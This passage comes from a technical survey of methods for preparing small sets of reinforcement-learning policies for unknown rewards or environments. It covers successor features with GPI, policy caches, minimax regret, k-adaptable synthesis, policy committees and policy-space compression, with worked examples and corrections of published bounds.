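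The comparison is therefore good evidence against using the worst-case criterion where doing nothing is always possible, but weaker evidence about other environments. In Zahavy and colleagues' own item grid, for example, empty cells had a separate feature, so no return vector was zero. The test rewards also left out the cases where both types are harmful, in which collecting nothing is best.

### Combining policies from Optimistic Linear Support

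Alegre and colleagues' method, SFOLS, doesn't need independent features or deterministic transitions. As before, it uses Optimistic Linear Support to choose training rewards at the corner weights, but it stores ψ(s, a) for each policy so the agent can use GPI. The stored policies also help train new ones. In the version for small state spaces, each new policy starts from the successor features of the stored policy that scores best on the new reward, and the agent explores using GPI.

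If the method runs to the end with exact training, the set contains an optimal policy for every weighting. Set-max then has zero regret, and so does GPI. For a set that is still incomplete, Alegre and colleagues prove that GPI's largest regret is at most the smaller of two numbers:

- the largest regret under set-max
- 2φ_max/(1 − γ) times the greatest distance from any allowed weight vector to the nearest one used for training, where φ_max is the greatest length of the feature vector at any step

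The distance bound comes from Barreto, Dabney and colleagues. It makes precise the idea that an agent should do well on a reward similar to one it has trained on. However, it already holds without GPI. Let wⱼ be the nearest training weights, ψⱼ the return vector of the policy trained on them, and ψ\* the return vector of an optimal policy for w. Since ψⱼ is optimal for wⱼ, we have wⱼ·(ψ\* − ψⱼ) ≤ 0, and therefore:

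w·ψ\* − w·ψⱼ ≤ (w − wⱼ)·(ψ\* − ψⱼ) ≤ |w − wⱼ| · 2φ_max/(1 − γ)

The last step holds because no return vector is longer than φ_max/(1 − γ). So the largest regret under set-max is at most the distance bound, and the theorem doesn't prove that combining policies helps. The evidence that it helps comes from experiments.

The clearest result is from Deep Sea Treasure, where each of ten treasures is the best target under some weighting, so a convex coverage set needs ten policies. With GPI, the agent behaved optimally for every weighting after three training runs, with three stored policies, whereas without GPI it took 13 runs to complete the stored set.

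SFOLS can't take full advantage of this by itself, because it uses the set-max value to choose rewards and decide when to stop. It would keep training after the third run even though the agent already had all the policies it needed. To stop earlier, a developer would have to measure how well GPI does at the remaining corner weights.

With the simulated robot arm, GPI did significantly better than set-max until the fifth run. Alegre and colleagues then changed the arm's task every 10,000 steps, drawing new weights at random. The agent with SFOLS's policies always did about as well as or better than agents with the other methods' policies.

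### Deciding whether to train another policy

An agent that encounters reward functions one at a time doesn't have to prepare for all of them in advance. *Policy Caches with Successor Features* (Nemecek and Parr, 2021) gives the agent a way to decide, for each new reward function, whether its stored policies are good enough or it should train another.

The method compares two numbers. The lower bound is the best value the agent can get by taking some first action and then following one stored policy. The upper bound applies when the new weights are a combination of old ones with non-negative coefficients, w = α₁w₁ + … + αₙwₙ. Any policy's value under w is then the same combination of its values under the old rewards, and none of those can exceed the old optimal values:

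v\*(w) ≤ α₁v\*(w₁) + … + αₙv\*(wₙ)

If several combinations produce w, a linear program finds the lowest upper bound. Alegre and colleagues show that Optimistic Linear Support uses this same bound. The agent trains a new policy if the gap between the upper and lower bounds, divided by the absolute value of the lower bound, exceeds a threshold η.

Suppose the orchard robot has trained on apple weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, where the optimal values are 10, 7 and 10, and the apple weight is now 0.6. The new weights are 0.8 times those for 0.5 plus 0.2 times those for 1, so no trip can be worth more than 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 10 = 7.6. The stored trip (8, 6) is worth 7.2. The gap of 0.4 is 5.6% of 7.2, so with η = 0.1 the robot doesn't train on the new weights. The trip (8, 6) is already the best one for these weights, though the robot can't verify this.

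Nemecek and Parr tested the rule in three environments:

| Environment | Base tasks | Later tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with objects to collect | 12 | 1,573 | With η = 0.1, the agent skipped about two-thirds of new policies |
| Grid with different kinds of terrain | 7 | 128 | With η = 0.01, it stored about a third fewer policies |
| Simulated robot arm | 12 | 286 | Stored policies stayed close to optimal, but the upper bound was loose |

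Nemecek and Parr averaged their results over 5,000 or 10,000 random orders of the later tasks. To make this many runs feasible, they trained a policy for every task beforehand and then simulated which ones the agent would have chosen to train. In the grid with objects, their upper bound was far tighter than the distance bound from Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, which grows with 1/(1 − γ).

The robot arm shows a drawback of relying on a guarantee. The agent's policies were already good enough for most tasks, but it couldn't verify this from the bounds, so a strict threshold would make it train policies it hardly needed. GPI may also do better than the lower bound, and the rule doesn't account for that.

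A cache also needs training time after the reward arrives, which the agent doesn't have under the order of events assumed so far. The upper bound only covers combinations of the base tasks. If every base task rewards collecting objects, for example, the agent has no upper bound for a reward that penalises collecting any object.

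## When the number of policies is fixed in advance

Keeping regret within ε for every reward may take more than the two or three policies a developer has room for. The ε-optimality criterion then can't be used to choose among the sets that are small enough, because none of them meets it. A common alternative is minimax regret, which means fixing the number of policies and choosing the set whose largest regret across rewards is lowest.

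Suppose the orchard robot can store only some of its five trips. By trying every combination, we can find the best set of each size:

| Number of trips | Set with the lowest largest regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (8, 6) | 4 |
| 2 | (10, 0), (4, 9) | 1.2 |
| 3 | (10, 0), (8, 6), (2, 9.8) | 0.29 |
| 4 | All except (0, 10) | 0.2 |
| 5 | All | 0 |

An owner who wants to lose at most 0.5 needs three trips. If there is room for only two, the worst-case criterion and minimax regret recommend different pairs:

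| Stored trips | Worst-case value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 6) and (4, 9) | 6.86 | 2 |
| (10, 0) and (4, 9) | 6 | 1.2 |

Storing (8, 6) and (4, 9) gives the highest worst-case value any set can have, but the robot earns 2 less than it could when only apples are worth anything. Replacing (8, 6) with (10, 0) removes that loss, but the robot then earns less at intermediate prices. An ε-optimal set always comes within ε of the best worst-case value, but when ε is 1.2, the two criteria can still select different sets.

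### One policy for two tasks

The conflict is easiest to see with a single policy. Suppose an agent will face one of two tasks, whose optimal values are 10 and 2, and it can prepare either policy A or policy B:

| Policy | Value on task 1 | Value on task 2 | Worst-case value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The worst-case criterion selects A, while minimax regret selects B. A earns 1 more than B on task 2 but 5 less on task 1. The loss on task 1 doesn't affect the worst-case criterion because both policies earn more on task 1 than on task 2. The criterion would still select A if the reward available on task 1 were a thousand times as large and B earned nearly all of it.

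Policy B has a regret of 1 on both tasks, so its worst-case value is at most 1 below the best possible value of 2. It is exactly 1 below, which shows the general bound can't be improved.

The conflict would disappear if the agent could store more policies. If the agent stored A together with a policy that earns 10 on task 1, it would have no regret on either task and a worst-case value of 2.

### A game against an adversary

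The statistician Leonard Savage suggested minimax regret in the 1950s, though he didn't endorse it. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012, first presented in 2009) applied it to agents whose designers know the reward only roughly. *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2009) proposed the same criterion.

In both papers, the agent commits to one policy and never gets to choose again. Regan and Boutilier describe this as a game. The agent picks a policy with return vector ψ. An adversary then picks the weights w, along with the policy that is best for them, whose return vector we can call ψ′. The agent loses the difference in value:

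minimax regret = min over ψ of (max over w and ψ′ of w·ψ′ − w·ψ)

Regan and Boutilier prefer minimax regret to the worst-case value, which they consider too conservative. Minimax regret penalizes a policy for doing badly on a reward only if some other policy would have done better on it.

### Finding the minimax regret policy

We can write the game as a linear program:

minimise δ, subject to w·ψ′ − w·ψ ≤ δ for every allowed w and every achievable ψ′

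The program has infinitely many constraints, so Regan and Boutilier add them as needed. They solve the program for a short list of adversary moves, find the adversary's best reply to the resulting policy, and add that reply to the list. When the best reply causes no more regret than the moves already listed, the policy is optimal.

For an orchard robot that can prepare only one policy but may randomise, the search could start with only the reward for apples on the list. The robot picks (10, 0) and has no regret under that reward. The adversary then adds the reward for pears, under which the regret is 10. With both rewards on the list, the robot does best by choosing (8, 6) with probability 5/7 and (4, 9) with probability 2/7, for an average of 6.86 baskets of each fruit. Its regret is then 3.14 under either reward and smaller under any reward in between, so the search stops. Randomising reduces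 the largest regret from 4 to 3.14.

Finding the adversary's best reply is the slow part. The regret of a single policy is a convex function of the weights, so it is largest at a corner of the weight set. The orchard's weight set has only two corners. Regan and Boutilier gave every state-action pair its own range of possible rewards, so a problem with ten states and five actions has 2⁵⁰ corners. They searched these with a mixed-integer program, which has a yes-or-no variable for each state-action pair. Letting these variables take fractional values made the search much faster, with an average error in minimax regret of well under 10%.

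Another approach is to list every policy that is optimal for some allowed reward, because the adversary never needs any other. Given the list, Xu and Mannor's linear program finds the minimax regret policy directly. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, build the list by dividing the possible rewards into regions, one for each optimal policy. Their algorithm starts in any region, crosses each boundary to find the neighbouring policies, and repeats until it finds no new ones. Its running time is proportional to the number of policies on the list, which can be enormous.

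Oh and Kim credit Xu and Mannor with showing that computing the minimax regret policy is NP-hard. A single policy with the best worst-case value is much easier to find. In Regan and Boutilier's comparison, finding one took only a pair of linear programs.

### Asking about the reward

When the number of policies is fixed, a developer can also reduce regret by learning more about the reward in advance. In Regan and Boutilier's method, the user answers questions such as "Is the reward for this action in this state at least 5?" Each answer halves the range of possible values for one reward. Each question is about the state-action pair with the highest score, which is the width of its range multiplied by how often the agent's policy or the adversary's policy uses that pair.

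On 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, this reduced minimax regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. The ranges still had 68% of their original total width, so most of the remaining uncertainty did not affect the choice of policy.

They also tried choosing questions with the worst-case policy. In a problem about allocating computing resources, the questions covered 12% of the 900 state-action pairs with the regret method and 68% with the worst-case method. On the random problems, the regret method even produced policies with better worst-case values after the first few questions, because its questions were more informative. This is evidence that regret helps identify which rewards matter, though the agent in these tests always had a single policy.

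### Several policies for a list of environments

So far only the reward has been unknown. *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, 2013) extends minimax regret to other uncertainty about the environment by sampling possible models of it. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) gives an efficient exact method for when the uncertainty at each state-action pair is independent of the rest. When it isn't, the method overestimates regret because it lets the adversary switch models partway through an episode.

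These methods produce one policy. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) allow k policies and assume that the agent learns the true model shortly before it acts. Their example is a rescue team preparing for a natural disaster. An inspection on the day will show which routes are blocked, but the team can practise only a few plans beforehand.

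They start from a finite list of models that share the same states and actions but may differ in their rewards, transition probabilities and starting states. They call the problem *k-adaptable policy synthesis*:

minimise, over sets of k policies, the maximum over models M of (optimal value in M − value of the best stored policy in M)

Each policy has to choose its action from the current state alone. If a policy's actions could also depend on earlier events, it could identify which model it was in and adapt, so one policy could replace several. Lutz and colleagues also exclude randomised policies, mainly to keep the search finite.

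The guarantee covers only the models on the list, so regret could be higher for a model in between.

### Splitting the list into groups

Any set of k policies divides the list of models into k groups, according to which policy is best in each model. We can also choose the groups first and then find the minimax regret policy for each group. Lutz and colleagues prove that the best grouping gives an optimal set of policies.

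Their algorithm, KAPS, searches for the groups and the policies together:

- **The outer search** adds models to groups one at a time, starting with those that conflict most. Adding a model to a group never lowers the group's minimax regret. If a partial grouping is already no better than the best complete solution found so far, KAPS abandons it.
- **The inner search** finds a policy for one group by requiring or forbidding particular actions in particular states. To bound the regret, it optimises each model separately under these restrictions, since a shared policy can't do better than that. It uses the optimal policy for the average of the models as a first guess.

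Without these bounds, the search would be infeasible. The smaller of two rescue problems has 12 models, 32 states and eight actions, so there are 2,047 ways to split the models into two groups and about 8 × 10²⁸ deterministic policies.

### Why sharing a policy is hard

Lutz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for one policy. They start from a logical formula made of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₅", and build one model for each clause. In every model, the agent goes through the variables in order and sets each to true or false. It earns a reward of 1 as soon as one of its choices satisfies that model's clause, and 0 otherwise.

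Each clause can easily be satisfied on its own, so a policy that doesn't know which model it is in has zero regret only if its choices satisfy all the clauses at once. Deciding whether such choices exist is 3-SAT, which is NP-hard. The published proof leaves out the effect of discounting, which makes later rewards worth less. Multiplying the reward by 1/γ for each variable the agent has already passed would repair the proof.

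In this construction, the difficulty comes from the transitions, which differ between models. If a finite list of models differed only in their weights w₁, …, wₙ, one linear program would find the best randomised policy:

minimise δ, subject to wᵢ·ψ ≥ v\*(wᵢ) − δ for every i, with ψ in the achievable region

### How much a second policy helps

Lutz and colleagues first tested KAPS with one policy and a limit of five minutes. They compared it with Ahmed and colleagues' exact method and with simpler approaches, such as taking the optimal policy for each model and keeping the one with the lowest regret over the whole list. These are some of the largest regrets:

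| Benchmark | Models | Best policy for a single model | Earlier exact method | KAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue after a disaster | 12 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Taxi with uncertain weather and passengers | 6 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Walking past obstacles in wind | 5 | 1.22 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Power management | 6 | 5.92 | 5.92 | 5.92 |
| Frozen Lake, 4 × 4 | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

KAPS proved that its answer was optimal on nine of 13 problems, compared with three for the earlier method.

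They then increased k. Adding a second policy reduced the regret from 5.92 to zero in power management and from 1.00 to zero in Frozen Lake. It also reduced the regret substantially on the other benchmarks, where later policies helped less.

In Frozen Lake, the agent slides around a grid and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal without falling into a hole. A regret of 1.00 means that, in some layout, the best single policy almost never reaches a goal that another policy would almost always reach. Two policies are enough to remove this problem in all seven layouts.

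The worst-case criterion would have been useless here. In one layout, holes occupy both cells next to the goal, so no policy can reach it. Every set of policies therefore has a worst-case value of 0, however well it does in the other six layouts.

Adding a third policy can help more than adding a second. In the earlier example, the agent takes one step of length 1 in any direction, and weight vectors have length at most 1. The best single randomised policy has a largest regret of 1. Two policies do no better, because their hull is a line segment and some point of the disc is always at least 1 away from it. Three policies can reduce the largest regret to 0.5.

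The tests with several policies used small problems, with 5 to 18 models each. KAPS can handle some larger problems. For a maintenance problem with two policies, it found provably optimal sets within about 100 seconds, with up to 501 states or 100 models. But it ran out of time on the larger Frozen Lake grids even with one policy.

### A continuous range of environments

*Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) replaces the finite list with a continuous set of possible transition probabilities and keeps the reward fixed. The paper evaluates a portfolio by its largest regret over all the resulting environments.

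Engelen and colleagues' first example is a motor with an unknown amount of slip, p, between 0 and 1. The agent chooses a calibration c from 0, 1/8, 2/8 and so on up to 1, and succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)². Storing only c = 1/2 gives a largest regret of 1/4. Storing 0, 1/2 and 1 reduces this to 1/16, and storing five evenly spaced calibrations reduces it to 1/64.

Slightly smaller portfolios would do equally well. Storing 1/4 and 3/4 also gives a regret of 1/16, and storing 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8 gives 1/64. The number of policies therefore grows in proportion to 1/√ε, as it did for rewards with two features.

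Adapting also raises the worst-case value in this example. No single policy can guarantee a success probability above 0.75, even if it randomises, but an agent that stores 1/4 and 3/4 and learns p before choosing succeeds with probability at least 0.9375. The earlier argument that adapting doesn't help doesn't apply here because the value isn't linear in p.

The worst environment can also be harder to find than the worst reward. In another of the paper's examples, the values of two policies differ by x(1 − x)/(4 − x), where x is an unknown probability. This difference is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and largest at x = 4 − 2√3, or about 0.54. The formula has this form because one of the policies can return to the same uncertain step several times.

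Engelen and colleagues prove two main results about how hard these problems are:

- **Checking a portfolio.** Deciding whether a given portfolio's regret is within a limit is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial inequality holds for all real values of its variables. This is true even if the policies are deterministic, the agent never returns to an earlier state, and the uncertainty at each state-action pair is independent.
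- **Finding a portfolio.** Deciding whether k policies can meet the limit is as hard as deciding whether some real numbers make such an inequality hold for all values of the other variables. The proof needs uncertainties that depend on one another, and the exact difficulty of the independent case is still open.

In practice, they use an approximation. They divide the range of environments into 100 cells, find an optimal policy for the middle of each, and estimate every policy's regret in every cell. They then group policies with similar patterns of regret and keep one from each group. Here are the largest regrets they found in 1,000 random environments, averaged over three runs:

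| Policies | Cooling a data centre | Flying a drone, small map | Flying a drone, large map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.28 | 0.053 | 0.126 |
| 2 | 3.86 | 0.032 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 2.82 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 2.79 | 0.002 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

Adding a second policy again helps more than adding any later one. But values in the data-centre task go up to 2,080, so even one policy loses less than 1% of that maximum. The true largest regret could also be higher than the largest found in the random environments.

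Engelen and colleagues compare these figures with the minimax regret of their best single candidate policy, and report that portfolios of every size, including those with one policy, do better on the three largest problems. A portfolio of one policy couldn't beat the best candidate if both figures measured the same thing. The comparison favours the portfolios because their figures use random environments, while the benchmark figure uses the least favourable environment in each cell.

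### Near-optimal on most tasks

When only a few policies are allowed, one unusual task can take up a large share of them. *Learning Policy Committees for Effective Personalization in MDPs with Diverse Tasks* (Ge, Lanier and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to reach a speed of 10, 12, 20, 22 or 100, and succeeds if it comes within 1 of the target. If regret is the distance from the target speed, the best two policies under minimax regret run at 16 and 100. The largest regret is then 6, but the agent succeeds only when the target is 100. Policies that run at 11 and 21 would succeed at the other four tasks.

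Ge and colleagues therefore look for a set of policies, which they call a committee, that is near-optimal on most tasks instead of all of them. A committee is an *(ε, 1 − δ)-cover* if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its best policy for a randomly drawn task has regret at most ε. They fix ε and the number of policies, and try to make δ as small as possible. In the example, running at 11 and 21 gives δ = 0.2 if all five speeds are equally likely. This approach requires a probability distribution over tasks, or a representative sample, and doesn't limit the regret on tasks the committee fails to cover.

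### Grouping similar tasks

Ge and colleagues group the tasks before training, so that they don't have to train a policy for every task. They describe each task by a list of numerical parameters and look for K representative points, so that as many tasks as possible are within a fixed distance of one of them in every parameter. If the tasks differ only in their rewards, and small changes in the parameters change the rewards only slightly, a policy trained for a representative is near-optimal for the tasks around it.

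Even placing one representative is hard when there are many parameters. The proof uses the maximum clique problem, which asks for the largest group of people in a network who all know one another. Each person becomes a task, with parameters chosen so that one representative can cover a group of tasks only if its people all know one another. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm for n tasks can guarantee a group within a factor of n^(1−t) of the largest that one representative can cover, for any t > 0.

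This construction needs as many parameters as there are tasks. For a small, fixed number of parameters, Ge and colleagues give an efficient *greedy intersection* algorithm. It draws a box around each task, containing every point that could represent it, and finds where the most boxes overlap. It picks a point in that overlap as a representative, removes the tasks that point covers, and repeats. For example, if two tasks have speeds of 10 and 12 and the allowed distance is 1, their boxes meet at 11.

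The greedy algorithm covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best K representatives could cover, minus an allowance for using only a sample of tasks. With three policies, 100 sampled tasks and 95% confidence, this allowance makes the lower bound negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing for samples of the size used in the experiments. For problems with many parameters, Ge and colleagues use gradient descent on a smoothed version of the objective, which has no such guarantee.

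### Choosing a policy by trial

An agent may not know which task or environment it has been given when it starts. Ge and colleagues suggest running every policy in the committee for a few episodes and keeping the one with the highest average return. They prove that the number of trials needed is proportional to the number of policies and doesn't depend on the number of states or actions. A small committee therefore speeds up adaptation, in addition to taking less work to prepare.

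Engelen and colleagues also choose by trial, with a bandit algorithm that gives more runs to policies that look promising. With ten policies for the data centre, the algorithm had identified the best one in only about half of the tests after 10,000 runs, though the policy it recommended was nearly as good. But they calculate the regret of their portfolios as if the agent picks the best policy immediately, so their figures don't include what it loses during the trials.

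### Committees for simulated robots

Ge and colleagues tested their full method, PACMAN, with three policies. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, a cheetah had to run at different speeds and a humanoid had to move in different directions. Each had 100 training tasks and 100 test tasks. In Meta-World, a robot arm learned 30 tasks and then faced 20 new ones, with different rewards and transitions. These tasks have no natural parameters, so they passed a written description of each task through a language model and used the model's internal representation instead.

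Here are the results after a short period of adaptation to new tasks:

| Test | PACMAN | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, average return | −54 | −138 |
| Humanoid, average return | 2,087 | 1,706 |
| Meta-World, success rate | 60% | 44% |

PACMAN trains a policy on each group of tasks with an existing method. In each row, the best alternative is that same method applied to all the tasks together, so the improvement comes from using several policies. The choice of groups also matters. In a Meta-World test without adaptation, PACMAN's groups led to a success rate of 48%, compared with 33% for the best standard clustering method and 25% for random groups. These are averages, so they don't show what share of tasks had a regret below ε.

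A larger committee isn't always better if its policies must be learned from training tasks. When Ge and colleagues raised K beyond the number needed to cover those tasks, each policy had fewer tasks to learn from and did worse on new ones. With exact planning, by contrast, an extra policy can never increase regret.

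## How many policies are needed when the reward can be anything

So far, the reward has either been defined by a few weights or come from a list. If it can instead be any function that gives each state-action pair a number between 0 and 1, the gap between the two criteria is as wide as possible.

One of the allowed rewards is 0 everywhere. Every policy earns 0 under it, so every set of policies has a worst-case value of 0, and the worst-case criterion can't be used to choose between sets. Allowing negative rewards doesn't help, because if all episodes have the same length, every policy is also equally good under a reward of −1 everywhere. By contrast, a set that is near-optimal for every reward can require an enormous number of policies.

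### One rewarded leaf

Suppose an agent starts at the root of a binary tree and turns left or right H times, reaching one of 2^H leaves. One leaf has reward 1, and every other node has reward 0. The agent learns which leaf has the reward only after preparing its policies. The optimal value is always 1, and a policy's value is its probability of reaching the rewarded leaf.

To keep regret below 1/2, the set must contain a policy for each leaf that reaches it with probability above 1/2. A policy's probabilities of reaching the leaves sum to 1, so no policy can do this for two leaves. The set therefore needs at least 2^H policies, which is 1,024 for 10 turns and over a million for 20.

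Randomised policies help a little if the agent can tolerate more regret. To keep regret to at most ε, the set must contain, for each leaf, a policy that reaches it with probability at least 1 − ε, so it needs at least (1 − ε)·2^H policies. With ten turns, a tolerance of 0.5 requires 512 policies, each choosing between two leaves with equal probability. Even a tolerance of 0.9 requires 103.

The tree has 2,047 states, about twice the number of policies needed. Other problems require far more policies than states. Suppose an agent walks through 100 rooms in a fixed order and presses one of two buttons in each. One button in each room gives a reward of 0.01, so the optimal value is 1. Achieving zero regret for every possible pattern of rewarded buttons requires 2^100 policies, one for each pattern.

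Tolerating a regret of 0.25 still requires an unmanageable number of policies. If coin tosses decide which buttons give a reward, any given policy gets 0.5 on average. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that a sum of independent random numbers lands far from its average, limits the policy's chance of getting 0.75 or more to e^(−12.5), or about 1 in 268,000. Covering every pattern therefore takes at least 268,000 policies.

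### How far greedy choices help

These lower bounds apply when the agent picks one policy and follows it to the end. With generalised policy improvement (GPI), an agent in the tree needs to store only one policy, which turns left or right at random. At each fork, the agent compares how likely random turns after each branch are to reach the rewarded leaf. Only one branch can lead there, so the agent always takes the correct turn.

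In the 100 rooms, any single policy is enough. The buttons don't affect which room comes next, so pressing the rewarded button always scores 0.01 more than pressing the other.

The agent needs fewer policies, but its stored evaluations must be precise and detailed. At the first fork of a ten-turn tree, the correct branch scores 1/512 and the other scores 0, so errors of about 0.001 in the two scores can make the agent choose the wrong branch. To compute exact scores for every possible leaf, the agent must also store which leaves lie beyond each branch, along with 10,240 non-zero probabilities, which is in effect a map of the tree.

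The random policy is no longer enough if several leaves can have rewards. Suppose one leaf on the left side is worth 1, the other left leaves are worth 0, and every leaf on the right is worth 0.49. Random turns on the left earn 1/512 on average, so the agent goes right and earns 0.49, and its regret is 0.51.

To avoid this mistake wherever the best leaf is, the agent needs, for each of the 512 left leaves, a policy that reaches that leaf from the left branch with probability at least 0.49. One policy can do this for at most two leaves, so the agent needs at least 256 policies. Even with GPI, this number grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. For zero regret, 512 policies are enough if each makes a different sequence of nine turns after the first fork. For each leaf beyond a later fork, some stored policy then leads there from that fork.

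### When features also describe the dynamics

The number of policies need not depend on the number of states if a few features describe the dynamics as well as the reward. In a *linear decision process*, usually called a linear MDP, each state-action pair has d known features. The expected reward and the probability of each next state are weighted sums of these features, and the weights can differ across the H steps. The earlier sections required only the reward to be linear in the features.

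The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. Both are linear in the features, so the optimal action values at step h have the form w_h·φ(s, a) for some weight vector w_h. The d entries of w_h determine the best action in every state at that step, even if there are infinitely many states.

Qiao and Wang (2022), in *Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, use this to build a finite set of policies:

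1. They choose finitely many weight vectors, so that every possible w_h is within ε/(2H) of one of them.
2. Each vector w gives a rule for acting, which is to take the action with the highest w·φ(s, a).
3. Each policy in the set uses one rule per step, and the set contains every combination of rules.

No feature vector is longer than 1, so the rule closest to w_h misjudges each action value by at most ε/(2H). Its choice of action then costs at most ε/H, and the costs over H steps add up to at most ε. The number of rules needed for each step is at most:

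(1 + 8H²√d/ε)^d

This number is very large, even though its logarithm grows only in proportion to d·log(1/ε). With ten features, the factor (1/ε)^d alone is ten billion for ε = 0.1 and 10²⁰ for ε = 0.01, and the other factors make the number much larger. With ten steps and ε = 0.1, which is 1% of the highest possible total reward, the bound is about 10⁴⁴ rules per step and 10⁴⁴⁰ policies.

The set is so large partly because it contains a near-optimal policy for every linear decision process with the same features, whatever the dynamics. If the agent knows the dynamics, the earlier rate for linear rewards applies and roughly halves the exponent, but that still leaves far too many policies to store.

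Such sets are useful in proofs because the number of samples an agent needs to estimate the values of N policies at once is proportional to log N. Even for 10⁴⁴⁰ policies, the natural logarithm is just over 1,000.

*Instance-Dependent Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Linear MDPs via Online Experiment Design* (Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2022) starts from a set of policies whose size has a logarithm of the same order. Its algorithm, Pedel, estimates the value of every policy in the set, eliminates those that are clearly not the best, then halves the tolerance and repeats. In the worst case it needs on the order of d²H⁶/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic and lower-order terms. This bound does not cover computing time, and no computer could keep a separate estimate for each of 10⁴⁴⁰ policies.

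Linear decision processes also restrict the reward to a weighted sum of the d features. To allow every function of state and action as a reward in the ten-turn tree, we would need a feature for each of its 2,046 turns, and the bound would be far larger than the 1,024 policies we could store instead.

### Compressing the policy space

Two policies that differ only at forks the agent never reaches behave identically, so there can be far fewer different behaviours than policies. A ten-turn tree has 1,023 forks and therefore 2^1,023 deterministic policies, but only 1,024 routes.

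In *Reward-Free Policy Space Compression for Reinforcement Learning*, Mutti, Del Col and Restelli (2022) try to remove this redundancy. They start with a family of policies, such as those a given neural network can represent, and look for a small finite subset that can replace the whole family under any reward.

They compare policies by how they divide their time. Let p(s, a) be the share of discounted time that a policy from the family spends on each state-action pair, and q(s, a) the share for a stored policy. The measure is a form of the Rényi divergence:

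D(p‖q) = Σ p(s, a)²/q(s, a), summed over all pairs

The divergence of a policy from a stored policy equals 1 if both spend the same share of their time on each state-action pair, and it is infinite if the first policy uses a pair that the stored policy never uses. A finite set of stored policies is a *σ-compression* if every policy in the family has a divergence of at most σ from at least one of them.

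Finding the smallest σ-compression is a set cover problem, like PALM's pruning step. Here each candidate covers the policies within σ of it. Mutti and colleagues conclude that the problem is NP-hard because set cover is. A full proof would also need to show that compression problems can represent the hard cases of set cover.

### A game between a leader and a follower

Instead of solving the set cover problem exactly, Mutti and colleagues treat it as a game. A leader places K policies, and a follower looks for the policy with the greatest divergence from the nearest of them. Their algorithm, PSCA, works as follows:

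1. Start with K = 1.
2. Adjust the follower's policy by gradient steps until it stops improving.
3. Move the leader's nearest policy slightly towards it, and repeat from step 2 until neither player can improve by small changes.
4. Check whether the leader's policies cover the whole family. If they don't, increase K by one and start again.

The check in step 4 is needed because the follower may have found only a local maximum. Computing the true largest divergence is also NP-hard, so PSCA uses a linear program to find an upper bound and stops when the bound is at most σ. PSCA works only when the environment's dynamics are known.

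Mutti and colleagues tested PSCA on River Swim, a row of six states in which the agent swims upstream or downstream and can fail when swimming upstream. With σ = 10, PSCA returned three policies. Two would have been enough, but the upper bound was too loose to confirm this.

They then set a reward of 100 for swimming upstream in the last state and used an existing algorithm, OPTIMIST, to find the best stored policy by trial. OPTIMIST found the best of the three PSCA policies in fewer than five iterations. With three evenly spaced policies, the final result was much worse, and with 20, OPTIMIST took much longer to find the best one. This supports using a small, well-chosen set, but the reward suited PSCA's policies, two of which swim upstream most of the time. The experiment didn't measure the largest regret over all rewards.

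### What a compression implies for value

Mutti and colleagues contrast their goal, a set of policies that is ε-optimal for any task, with Zahavy and colleagues' worst-case criterion. A set can meet the divergence condition without being near-optimal for every task. Suppose an agent chooses among four outcomes at every step. The uniformly random policy has a divergence of 4 from each pure policy and less from any mixture, so by itself it is a σ-compression for σ = 4. But if one outcome is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, the random policy earns a quarter of the optimal value.

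By contrast, the four pure policies have zero regret for every reward that depends only on the outcome, but they aren't a σ-compression for any σ. The random policy reaches all four outcomes and each pure policy reaches only one, so the divergence is infinite. The condition is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for low regret.

For rewards between −R and R, Mutti and colleagues state that the regret is at most:

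R/(1 − γ) · √(log σ)

The same example shows that this bound is slightly too low. If one outcome has a reward of R and the others have −R, the random policy's regret is 1.5R/(1 − γ), but the formula gives 1.18R/(1 − γ). Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound on how much two probability distributions can differ, gives a factor of √(2 log σ) instead, which raises the bound in this example to 1.67R/(1 − γ).

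When σ = 10, as in River Swim, the corrected bound on regret is 2.15R/(1 − γ). No policy can have a regret above 2R/(1 − γ), so the bound gives no guarantee about value. To guarantee a regret of at most 10% of that maximum, σ would have to be about 1.02.

The condition is more useful for collecting data. An agent can run one policy and estimate the value of another by reweighting the data, which is called importance sampling. D(p‖q) determines how noisy the estimate is. With N independent samples from a suitable stored policy, the error is at most R/(1 − γ)·√(σ/(δN)) with probability at least 1 − δ. For σ = 10 and 95% confidence, 20,000 samples reduce this bound to 0.1R/(1 − γ).

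Once the reward is known, the agent can run the stored policies, use the data to evaluate every policy in the original family, and choose the one with the best estimate. Mutti and colleagues prove a regret bound for this method that shrinks as the data grows, though they note that searching an infinite family is difficult in general.

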